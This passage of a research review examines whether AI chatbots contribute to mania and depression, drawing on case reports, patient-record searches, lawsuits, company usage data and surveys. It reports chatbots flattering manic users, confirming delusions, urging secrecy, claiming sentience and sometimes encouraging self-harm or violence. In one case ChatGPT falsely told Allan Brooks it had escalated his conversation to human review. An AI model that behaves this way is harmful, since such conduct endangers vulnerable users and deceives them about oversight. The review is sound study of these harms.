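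The doctors decided he lacked the capacity to consent to admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act, which allows up to 28 days for assessment and treatment. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, along with medication for sleep. His family restricted his access to his laptop, and the staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan for devices. The ban limited his legal right to receive information, but Shah and Morrin considered it proportionate because he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use at the time, and because the ban was temporary and the staff kept it under review.

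Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal, his grandiose ideas faded and his insight improved. When he went home, the chatbot restriction stayed in place with his consent. He then spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private hospital. He was hypomanic on arrival and stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice, but recovered over the next few weeks.

No one can tell how much the ban helped, because it began at about the same time as the medication, the sleep treatment and a period without drugs. He also refused olanzapine a second time, with no sign that a chatbot influenced him, so he might have refused it the first time, in the emergency department, even without ChatGPT's advice.

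The man later called his illness a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He wrote that he had come to trust AI because he had used it reliably for years at home and at work. The conversation never had to end, because the computer could always reply. He grew attached to it and ignored his family, friends and doctors. When he put the same prompt into a different language model (he does not say which one, or when), he got a suggestion to speak to a doctor. His account deserves weight, but he wrote it after he had recovered and after the ward staff had taught him about the limits of AI health advice, so their explanation may have influenced his.

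Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Their patient had also lost a great deal of sleep, was under stress at work, owed money from gambling and was still grieving for a parent. He would need long-term follow-up before anyone could say whether he has bipolar disorder. The case is strongest as a record of what a very widely used model wrote to a man who was manic, delusional and asking whether he was ill.

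### Cases without recreational drugs

Psychiatrists in Denmark have reported a manic episode in a man in his twenties who took no drugs or medication and drank little. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and his blood tests, ECG and neurological examination were normal. He was under strain from finishing a master's thesis while both his parents and another close relative were seriously ill.

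About three months before his admission, the patient uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him, and he began writing to ChatGPT much more. Over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT confirmed these ideas and urged him not to share them with people who would not understand. He contacted several politicians and spent two days walking around the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave.

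The man is certain that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. This is the best published case for a causal role in mania, but it is less clear than they suggest. Many people have a first manic episode in their twenties with no chatbot involved. His symptoms also eased in hospital while he was still writing to ChatGPT and it was still confirming his delusions. He had received one injection of a sedative and never took the prescribed antipsychotic. His improvement on the ward may have been partly an act, since he later said that he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out. But three weeks after discharge, his delusions had gone.

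His family noticed that he slept less on a trip eight weeks before admission, but his smartwatch recorded about eight hours a night over the whole period. Lost sleep has the most evidence of the four routes to mania that Østergaard proposes in *Chatbots and delusions*, yet it seems to have mattered little here. His spending and sexual drive had not increased. The doctors at first considered both brief psychotic disorder and mania, and they settled on mania only after one of them read the chat log months later and saw how grandiose he had been.

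Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports another London case, in which a 13-year-old girl's parents brought her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion that came and went, and bizarre behaviour. She spoke fast, had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents took away her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it.

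A physical illness was a serious possibility. She had a cold, a slight fever and a fast heartbeat, and her confusion fluctuated, which is more typical of an infection or another medical problem than of mania. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Extensive tests found no underlying disease, although she probably had a viral infection. Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks on olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and she now has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorders and earlier depressive symptoms, so she might well have developed the illness anyway. The chatbot could still have brought on the first episode sooner or made it worse, most obviously by keeping her awake.

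The woman in *You're Not Crazy* who thought she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT fell ill twice, which allows a rare comparison. Her doctors considered manic psychosis a possible diagnosis both times. Before the first episode, she had been taking a stimulant and an antidepressant, had gone without sleep, and had received much encouragement from GPT-4o. After she recovered, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, which had moved her to GPT-5, and found the new model much harder to manipulate. Three months later, she slept badly because of air travel and the delusions returned, this time largely without ChatGPT's encouragement.

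The case report acknowledges that the chatbot's role might have been coincidental, because short sleep and the stimulant were present in both episodes, while strong validation from the chatbot was present in only one. But a second episode can need less of a trigger than the first, and the patient's chat logs show that GPT-4o helped her develop the delusion during the first episode. The report mentions no blood tests or brain scan, so it does not rule out other physical causes.

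Wrong information from a chatbot can also lead to a medical illness with psychiatric symptoms. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) includes the case of a 60-year-old man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after using a chatbot. The bromide poisoned him, and he became paranoid and started to hallucinate. He was not manic, and the wrong information harmed him without flattery or long conversations. Doctors who looked only at the tone of his chats would have missed the poisoning.

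Most of the 35 "cases" in that review are other reviews, commentaries and studies. Only two record manic symptoms in patients. One is the Danish records search. The other is a series of three autistic patients, including a 30-year-old man who had mania with psychosis and three hospital stays after heavy ChatGPT use. He closely resembles Jacob Irwin, who is suing OpenAI, and may be the same person, so it would be a mistake to count him as further evidence.

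### Daniel R., a teaching case

One of the most vivid histories of hypomania and chatbots describes a hypothetical patient, Daniel R., a 27-year-old self-employed software developer with bipolar II. The case comes from the Society of Digital Psychiatry's *SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use*, a short course for clinicians held in June 2026 in partnership with the journal *JMIR Mental Health*. The course materials call the case hypothetical, and the organisers, Ledley and Granof (2026), describe all the cases as "hypothetical composites, not real patients" in *What SODP's Learning Collaborative Revealed*.

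According to the case notes from SODP, Daniel has been stable on the mood stabiliser lamotrigine for about two years. He knows his early warning signs, which are shorter sleep and a feeling that he has never thought so clearly. He has twice contacted his clinician early when he began sleeping less. Then, over three weeks, he spends his nights writing with a general-purpose chatbot, and an old book project grows into a theory of more than 200 pages that unites consciousness, software architecture, representation and Nietzsche. He sleeps two or three hours a night and tapers his lamotrigine because he thinks it is dulling his mind. This time his partner alerts the clinician.

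Daniel regards the chatbot as a "thought partner" rather than a friend. He values it because it keeps up with him, never challenges the project and is available at three in the morning. At one point the chatbot treats an unrelated saying about baking as confirmation of his theory. One question for clinicians in the notes is whether flattery is the main danger, or whether the chatbot does more harm simply by being available at night, whatever it writes. According to the notes, AI can also make a hypomanic manuscript look polished, which makes it harder for anyone, including the author, to judge the quality of the ideas.

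Daniel is invented, so his case is not evidence that any of this happens. It shows what specialists consider plausible and is presumably based in part on patients they have met, but no one can check which parts are. His notes date the symptoms and the night sessions to the same three weeks, so even in a case written for teaching, the reader cannot tell which started first. Ledley and Granof report that, for every case on the course, experienced clinicians disagreed about treatment.

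### Searches of patient records

Case reports cover only the patients somebody chose to write about. To get a less selective picture, Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked through more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note and agreed that 38 patients had notes compatible with harm from a chatbot. They then sorted these patients by their main problem.

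| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidality or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Mania, hypomania or mixed state | Fewer than 5 |
| Depression | Fewer than 5 |
| Obsessions or compulsions, anxiety, ADHD symptoms, stress, other | Fewer than 5 in each group |

Danish privacy rules did not allow the researchers to report exact counts below five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

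Mania therefore accounted for four patients at most, or about a tenth of the 38. Much of the publicity suggested a larger share. Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, was fairly carefully worded, listing delusions first and mentioning only a "potential worsening" of mania. But other outlets gave mania the same prominence as delusions. Digital Watch ran the headline *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania*. Gioino (2026), in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal*, wrote that "a very high percentage" of cases showed chatbots reinforcing delusions and manic episodes. Delusions and mania together made up at most 15 of the 38 cases, and suicidality and eating disorders were each more common than mania.

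The headlines may still be more accurate than the table suggests, because the table counts each patient in only one group. Someone with grandiose delusions during a manic episode could be among the 11 with delusions, and the published figures don't show how many of those 11 were manic.

The researchers also used a broad definition of harm, which included patients whose delusions were merely about a chatbot. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search for patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, and its results suggest that the broad definition matters. Of 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI, 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it. Three raters judged that another 28 had "AI psychosis", and the remaining 17 had used AI without apparent effect. The raters thought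 that AI had amplified an existing problem in about two thirds of the "AI psychosis" group, and six in ten of that group were in their first psychotic episode. The search excluded patients with mania but no psychosis, and no similar search for mania seems to exist.

However, both searches must have missed many users. The Danish notes mentioned chatbots for only one patient in about 430, though far more of them must have used one by 2025. Staff did not routinely ask. The young Danish man with the diary told the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to ChatGPT, but nobody followed this up until he contacted a journalist half a year after his discharge. Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. There probably are more cases, but constructive uses are likely to be under-recorded too, since doctors have little reason to write down that a patient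 had a helpful conversation.

Depression is surprisingly rare in these records, given how many more people are depressed than manic, though some of the six patients in the group for suicidality and self-harm may also have been depressed. This rarity is weak evidence that chatbots are safe for depressed people. A manic patient who contacts politicians or turns down medication on a chatbot's advice leaves clear evidence. But if a chatbot made a depressed patient brood a little more each evening, the patient and the doctor would probably both attribute the brooding to the depression.

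### Lawsuits

The best-known story about mania and a chatbot comes from a lawsuit. Jacob Irwin, an autistic man from Wisconsin who worked in cybersecurity, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. This account of his illness consists entirely of allegations from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which his lawyers wrote to argue his side of the case.

Irwin had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for coding and other work. After a breakup in December 2024, he kept sending 10 to 20 messages a day. In April 2025 he began discussing physics and his feelings with it. By 18 May he believed that he had worked out how to travel faster than light. ChatGPT told him that his theory was one of the most robust ever proposed. When he said that a talk with his mother had grounded him, it replied that she had looked at him as if he were still 12. He sent 467 messages on 18 and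 19 May, after days without sleep, and 1,460 on 21 and 22 May, an average of about one every two minutes over the 48 hours.

On 26 May his mother took him to an emergency department, and a hospital admitted him "for mania/psychosis". He left within a day. On the way home he tried to get out of the moving car, and two days later he was back in hospital, this time against his will. He spent 63 days in hospital between May and August. In June a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". This is not a mood disorder, although his sleeplessness, energy and grandiosity, and the hospital's wording, suggest mania.

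The dates in the complaint count against the idea that chatting kept Irwin's illness going. He returned to hospital on 28 June, believing that he was a computer under AI's control, and again on 25 July. His lawyers state that he had not used ChatGPT for about two months when he opened it again on 26 July. If these dates are right, he relapsed twice without using it. His lawyers could reply that the earlier conversations had started an illness that then continued on its own, as manic and psychotic episodes often do. When he returned to ChatGPT, it greeted him as "you glorious maniac", drawing on its saved memories.

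The complaint also emphasizes a "self-assessment" in which ChatGPT listed its own failures, including encouraging him to use it too much. The original chat logs are much better evidence, because ChatGPT wrote the self-assessment after his mother asked it what went wrong. Her question already implied the criticism, as Østergaard's did at the end of his role play.

Irwin told ABC News that AI "made me think I was going to die". On 3 February 2026, a California judge ordered that his case be handled together with similar ones (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order is procedural and does not rule on any of the claims. In Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his lawyers argue that the product was defective and negligently designed, and that OpenAI should have warned its users.

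In a newer suit, Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, says he told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication. According to Tech Justice Law's *OpenAI Ignored Internal Research*, he alleges that ChatGPT stored this information and used it to seem closer to him, fuelled his mania and supported his plans to harm himself. He survived a suicide attempt. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) reports that this is the first such complaint to focus on disabled users. If Lines is right, the model had been given the most useful fact about his risk and did not use it to protect him. But the allegation comes from one side, and only the full chat log would show what the model did with the information.

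Newspaper stories are weaker evidence still. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) reviewed 71 articles on 36 alleged cases of psychiatric harm. Of the 61 reports for which they could classify the evidence, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents. More than half concerned suicides, which reflects what newspapers cover more than what usually happens. The search terms included "psychosis", "suicide" and "delusion" but not "mania", so the review could easily have missed manic cases.

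### Did the chatbot or the mania come first?

Mania could explain the heavy chatbot use in all these cases, even if the chatbots did no harm. A person who sleeps two hours a night has about six more hours to fill while most people are asleep. Before chatbots, manic people filled notebooks and telephoned their friends at night. Irwin's 730 messages a day are about what one would expect from a manic person with ChatGPT on his phone.

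If a chatbot caused the mania, heavy use should have begun before the first changes in sleep, energy and speech. The London man had taken drugs before the conversation in his transcript, which supports Shah and Morrin's view. Heavy use seems to have come first for the 13-year-old girl, who started her chats three months before she went to hospital, and for the Danish man, who uploaded his diary about a month before his family noticed a change. But early hypomania is easy to miss, and the Danish man's sudden urge to have a machine analyse 200 pages of his diary might itself have been an early symptom.

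Even if heavy chatbot use clearly came before a mood episode, that would not show that it caused the episode, because so many people use chatbots. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in two thousand was manic or hypomanic on any given day, as the prevalence figures for bipolar disorder imply, then about 400,000 users would have been in that state even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of them would, by chance, have been using it heavily for months beforehand. A few dozen case reports and lawsuits are therefore compatible with a large effect, a small one or none.

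Clinical records also can't show how common the harm is. The 38 Danish patients don't give a rate among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of the 53,974 patients used chatbots, how often they used them, or how many became manic without them. Estimates of how many users show signs of mania have to come from the companies' own data, such as OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of users a week for psychosis and mania combined, and those data don't show the cause either.

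The two explanations are compatible, and the most likely one is probably a mixture, in which the illness increases chatbot use and the use then worsens the illness, as Olisaeloka and colleagues describe for AI psychosis. A developer would then have good reason to act even if the chatbot had not started the illness, because a milder or shorter episode could save someone's job or marriage. Better evidence would include dates for both the conversations and the symptoms. Chat logs record exact times, and a wearable device records sleep without relying on the patient's memory. The Danish man had both, but his psychiatrists published only his average night's sleep, so readers cannot check whether the short nights came before or after the long conversations.

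## What conversation logs, usage statistics and surveys show

Hospital records cover people who became ill enough to see a psychiatrist and whose notes happened to mention a chatbot. Chatbot companies can study all their users, but they see only what people type and rarely know who has a diagnosis. Outside researchers mostly rely on surveys and on logs that users donate.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is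 about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

The first figure combines psychosis and mania, and OpenAI gives none for mania alone. It gives none for depression either, saying that its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. These numbers may therefore miss depressed users who never mention suicide and hypomanic users, whose messages would not look like an emergency. The first figure also includes false alarms. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, even a good detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones, and that small changes in method can change the result substantially.

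Judging roughly from the rates for users and messages, most of what the flagged users write must look ordinary. If they sent as many messages as other users, about one in seven of their messages would show signs of illness. If they sent more, as manic people probably do, the proportion would be lower.

If 1% of users had bipolar I and were manic or hypomanic in about 9% of weeks, as Judd and colleagues' patients were, then 0.09% of users would be in that state in any given week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. That is slightly more than OpenAI's 0.07%. But household surveys found bipolar I in only 0.6% of adults, and Judd and colleagues' patients were fully manic in only 2.3% of weeks. With those figures, the expected share would be about 0.014%.

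| Users with bipolar I | State counted | Share of weeks | Users expected in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Mania or hypomania | 9% | 0.09% |
| 0.6% | Mania or hypomania | 9% | 0.05% |
| 1% | Full mania only | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| 0.6% | Full mania only | 2.3% | 0.01% |

OpenAI was looking for emergencies, so the lower rows may be the fairer comparison. However, its figure includes people with schizophrenia and other psychotic illnesses, whom the table leaves out, and manic people may be more likely than others to open ChatGPT in a given week. The 0.07% is therefore compatible with ChatGPT causing many episodes, causing none or even preventing a few. It is still good evidence of need, because several hundred thousand people a week may be writing to ChatGPT while seriously ill. For evidence about cause, OpenAI could compare the rates before and after a change to the model, such as the short-lived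 sycophantic update of April 2025.

### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, behaved in 1.5 million conversations on its consumer site during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models, rather than people, read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model graded the rest for, among other things, "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. It graded this risk as severe if Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

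About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, were graded severe. In 0.048%, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers could count only users who revealed this in the same conversation.

The similarity between the 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. One person can have dozens of conversations in a week, and a user can pick up a false belief without being ill.

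Some of the severe conversations would be dangerous for a manic user. People wrote that they were prophets, gods or chosen ones, and Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy", without suggesting they talk to a professional. Their claims grew as Claude affirmed them. In 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential, Claude mostly went wrong by agreeing with the user's existing beliefs, and seldom by inventing things. The conversations also tended to get worse as they went on, as Dohnány and colleagues' feedback loop predicts. Such beliefs are common in mania but also occur in schizophrenia, and the grading scheme has no category for mania, so nobody can tell how many of these users were manic.

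The method would miss much of what matters in hypomania. Someone who has slept for three hours and spends the night on a plausible business plan has no delusion for Claude to confirm. If they spend the night programming, the first filter might discard the whole conversation as technical. About 40% of the conversations were about software development. Fewer than 1% of these raised moderate or severe concerns of any kind the researchers graded, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The low rate shows that people seldom ask Claude what to believe or how to live while they are coding, but it doesn't show that coding with Claude all night is safe for someone who is becoming manic.

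The study also supports the worry about training on users' approval. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. The proportion of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why. Anthropic had released new models around then, but different people may also have started giving feedback.

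### Logs from people who reported harm

Overall rates show little about how a conversation develops over weeks. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public appeal, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Two people supplied nearly half of the messages.

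The study examined delusions and excluded logs that showed none. It is relevant to mania because many of the beliefs were grandiose. Nine of the 19 people had developed pseudoscientific theories, four believed they had supernatural powers, and one tried to found a church.

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and listed 28 behaviors to look for in users' and chatbots' messages, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every message for them. It flagged 15.5% of users' messages for delusional thinking, 37.5% of chatbots' messages for attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2% of chatbots' messages for misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient.

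The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, more than 70% and more than 80%. Both overstate the problem, because the researchers count a plain summary of what the user has just written as sycophancy, and good therapists often summarise. More than a third of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas were of great importance. This figure is more relevant to mania, because it measures the kind of encouragement that Østergaard worried about.

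All these percentages may be too high. The researchers checked Gemini's coding against their own reading of 560 messages. In the randomly chosen half, Gemini applied a code 49 times, while the majority of human readers did so only 25 times. But the researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent and removed the false positives, which left 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages.

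The chatbots handled these crises inconsistently. After suicidal messages, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it 9.9% of the time. They responded even worse to violent thoughts, discouraging them in 16.7% of cases and encouraging them in a third. The paper also gives 17% for encouragement, probably by mistake, since that is the discouragement figure. There were few messages of either kind, and a few people may have written most of them.

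On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or attributed grand significance to the user. The chatbot's praise may have kept people writing, or the most absorbed users may have drawn more praise from it.

None of the 28 codes covers sleep, energy or speed of thought, and the researchers had no official diagnoses, so the study cannot show how many of the 19 users were manic. Eleven of the logs have timestamps, so someone could search them for nights when a user sent messages without a break. That would be much better evidence of mania than anything the users believed.

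### Allan Brooks's transcripts

The longest single conversation that an outsider has described in detail is probably that of Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month in May 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts of more than a million words with Brooks's permission and described them in a blog post, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). According to the post, ChatGPT also led Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. It urged him to alert the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam.

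Press accounts and Adler treat this as a delusional episode. The beliefs were as grandiose as those of many manic patients, and contacting the authorities about a discovery is also typical of mania. The length of the transcripts is weaker evidence of mania than it seems, because a million words in four weeks is about 36,000 a day. Brooks could have read that much in two to three hours a day and still slept. A diagnosis of mania would depend on his sleep, energy and speech, and Adler set out to judge ChatGPT's behaviour, not to diagnose Brooks.

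Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts, though this does not mean that anyone at OpenAI saw a warning at the time. The flags suggest that a company might notice a conversation like this by checking what its chatbot writes, which is easier than working out from a user's messages whether he is ill.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that someone should report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". He asked if that was true, and it assured him that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a review or see whether an automatic system has flagged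 a conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm to him. The team sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and, after he complained, a general message about chatbots making mistakes. False promises of help could be dangerous in any mood episode, because a manic person may regain insight only briefly, and a suicidal person may stop looking for help if they think it is already coming.

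### Reports from users and their relatives

The Human Line Project also collects written accounts of harm through its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts received between August 2025 and February 2026, 95 from the users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Pairs of clinicians coded each account. They found delusions in 102 accounts and mania in only 16, although 29 mentioned lost sleep and 60 described grandiose beliefs.

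Mania is probably undercounted here. The relatives' form had checkboxes for psychosis, delusions and anxiety but not for mania, so relatives had to describe it unprompted. The clinicians agreed with each other more about mania than about delusions, though.

Users and relatives also described different things.

| Feature | Users' own accounts | Accounts by others |
|---|---|---|
| Mania | 5.3% | 12.2% |
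| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Depression | 10.5% | 2.2% |

Loss of insight in mania could explain why relatives reported it more often than users did, while the reverse was true of depression. Relatives may also write only about the most severe cases, and with only 16 accounts of mania and 12 of depression, the difference could be due to chance. Still, a developer who relies on users' own complaints will probably hear too little about mania.

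Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's sycophantic update and its memory of earlier chats both arrived in April. Chatbot use was also growing quickly, and the press began to cover such cases that summer, which would have prompted people to see their own experience as one of them. The same few people may appear in several of these sources, because the Human Line Project supplied some of Moore and colleagues' logs and some of those participants had already told their stories to journalists.

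### Depression and the frequency of AI use

Surveys can reach people who have had no crisis, and the largest ones concern depression. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About one in ten used AI every day, and 32% of these daily users had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, the odds of having such symptoms were 1.29 times as high for daily users (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Daily users scored about one point higher on the 0-to-27 depression questionnaire than people who never used AI.

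Social media use did not explain the difference. Personal use of AI was associated with depression, but use for work or school was not. People who used AI several times a day scored no higher than those who used it once a day, which is weak evidence against the idea that each extra hour does more damage.

The survey questioned everyone only once, so it cannot show whether AI use or depression came first. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that AI use may cause depression, depression may lead people to use AI, or neither may cause the other. Some depressed people probably do turn to AI because they are depressed. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of about 1,800 US adults, 35.3% used AI in a typical week to discuss or manage their mental health. The odds of doing so were 1.71 times as high for people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety.

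*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the 2025 survey, follows survey respondents over time, using data from June 2024 to January 2025. It treats them as if they had taken part in a trial, comparing frequent AI users with otherwise similar people. Those who used AI several times a week or more later scored 0.18 points lower on depression than the others, a difference well within chance (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). That range excludes a rise of one point, so the difference in the 2025 survey probably does not come mainly from AI making people depressed.

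This is the better of the two designs, but it has a serious weakness. Only 16.3% of the 19,099 initial participants answered the follow-up, and those who had become depressed may have been less likely to answer. The data also end before the sycophantic update. An average close to zero can also hide harm to a small group, such as people with bipolar disorder, who make up perhaps 1% of respondents.

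What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between overall use and depressive symptoms. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship or programming had slightly more. These associations were all tiny (standardised coefficients below 0.1), and the result for programming might reflect the strain of a computing degree.

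*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a review, describes a Taiwanese study of 1,040 adults in which scores on a scale of problematic ChatGPT use rose with both depression and time spent using it. Vasiliu warns that the evidence is mostly cross-sectional and that nobody has drawn a clear line between heavy and harmful use.

These surveys did not measure mania. The nearest comparison is *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey in which people who used AI several times a day or more reported more distress from psychosis-like experiences than less frequent users, by about half a standard deviation. People who had never used AI scored about the same as those who had, so any link is with very heavy use. In Perlis and colleagues' 2025 survey, the difference in depression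 between daily users and others was smaller, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. Manic people are likely to be heavy users too, and the psychosis survey, like the others, cannot separate cause from effect.

### Benefits that users report

Many people with mental health problems already use chatbots for support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites two surveys of people with a past or present mental health condition, in which 49% of 499 Americans and 38% of 771 Dutch adults had used chatbots this way. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of American adolescents and young adults, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health. Of these, 66.7% found the advice somewhat helpful and 25.0% found it very helpful. Almost two thirds had told nobody that they had asked, which helps to explain why doctors' notes rarely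 mention chatbots.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of people with serious problems. It covered 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support in the past year and had recently had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves, received psychiatric care or had symptoms of a diagnosed condition. About half had had suicidal thoughts during the year, and 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only about 30% mentioned the cost of professional help. A chatbot may be easiest to talk to for depressed people whose guilt makes them wrongly believe that their friends would rather not hear from them.

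Three quarters of the participants said that their conversations with AI were often helpful or relieving, and 3.0% said that they were often harmful. But when asked more specific questions, 54.0% said that a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. So did 19 of the 21 participants who had been psychiatric inpatients that year. People who used AI more frequently did not report more of these experiences. Those with the most severe problems may have raised the subjects that chatbots handle worst, or judged the replies differently.

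Varadarajan and colleagues also asked what had helped. Participants whose chatbots helped them organise their thoughts reported better outcomes and were more likely to have put off acting on an urge to harm themselves. Those whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend or relative had twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions to seek professional help were not detectably associated with seeking it, perhaps because so many participants were already in care. These findings rely on participants' memories, and people who were already feeling better may have been more willing to accept a suggestion.

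Of seven qualities, participants valued honesty about uncertainty most and emotional warmth least, though they considered both important. Nearly three quarters had encountered sycophancy, which was more closely associated with bad outcomes than any other chatbot behaviour. These views are hard to reconcile with the thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data. The different samples may explain some of the conflict, but people may also want honesty when they think about it calmly and still enjoy flattery when they receive it. If so, a developer would do better to ask users what they want while they are well.

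The participants differed most over what a chatbot should do when someone says they are thinking of suicide. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year wanted it to provide crisis resources or connect the person to a human, while those with several signs of risk had almost no preference between that and continuing the conversation. One participant feared going into hospital because nobody else could look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

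Surveys like this are less suited to mania. A hypomanic person who feels brilliant will probably rate a chatbot that agrees with them as very helpful, and someone in full mania is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire carefully. There is also little evidence from patients. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, October 2026) says that the field still lacked a naturalistic account of how patients with mental disorders use chatbots. For bipolar disorder, researchers would need to ask the same people about their mood, sleep and chatbot use every week, then ask them after an episode whether the advice still looked helpful.

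## What experiments with human participants show

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, so a difference that appears afterwards was probably caused by the chatbot. Surveys and logs cannot show whether chatbots change people's mood or unwell people simply use them more. Researchers have run experiments on depression, loneliness and sycophancy, but there seem to be none on mania.

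### Therabot

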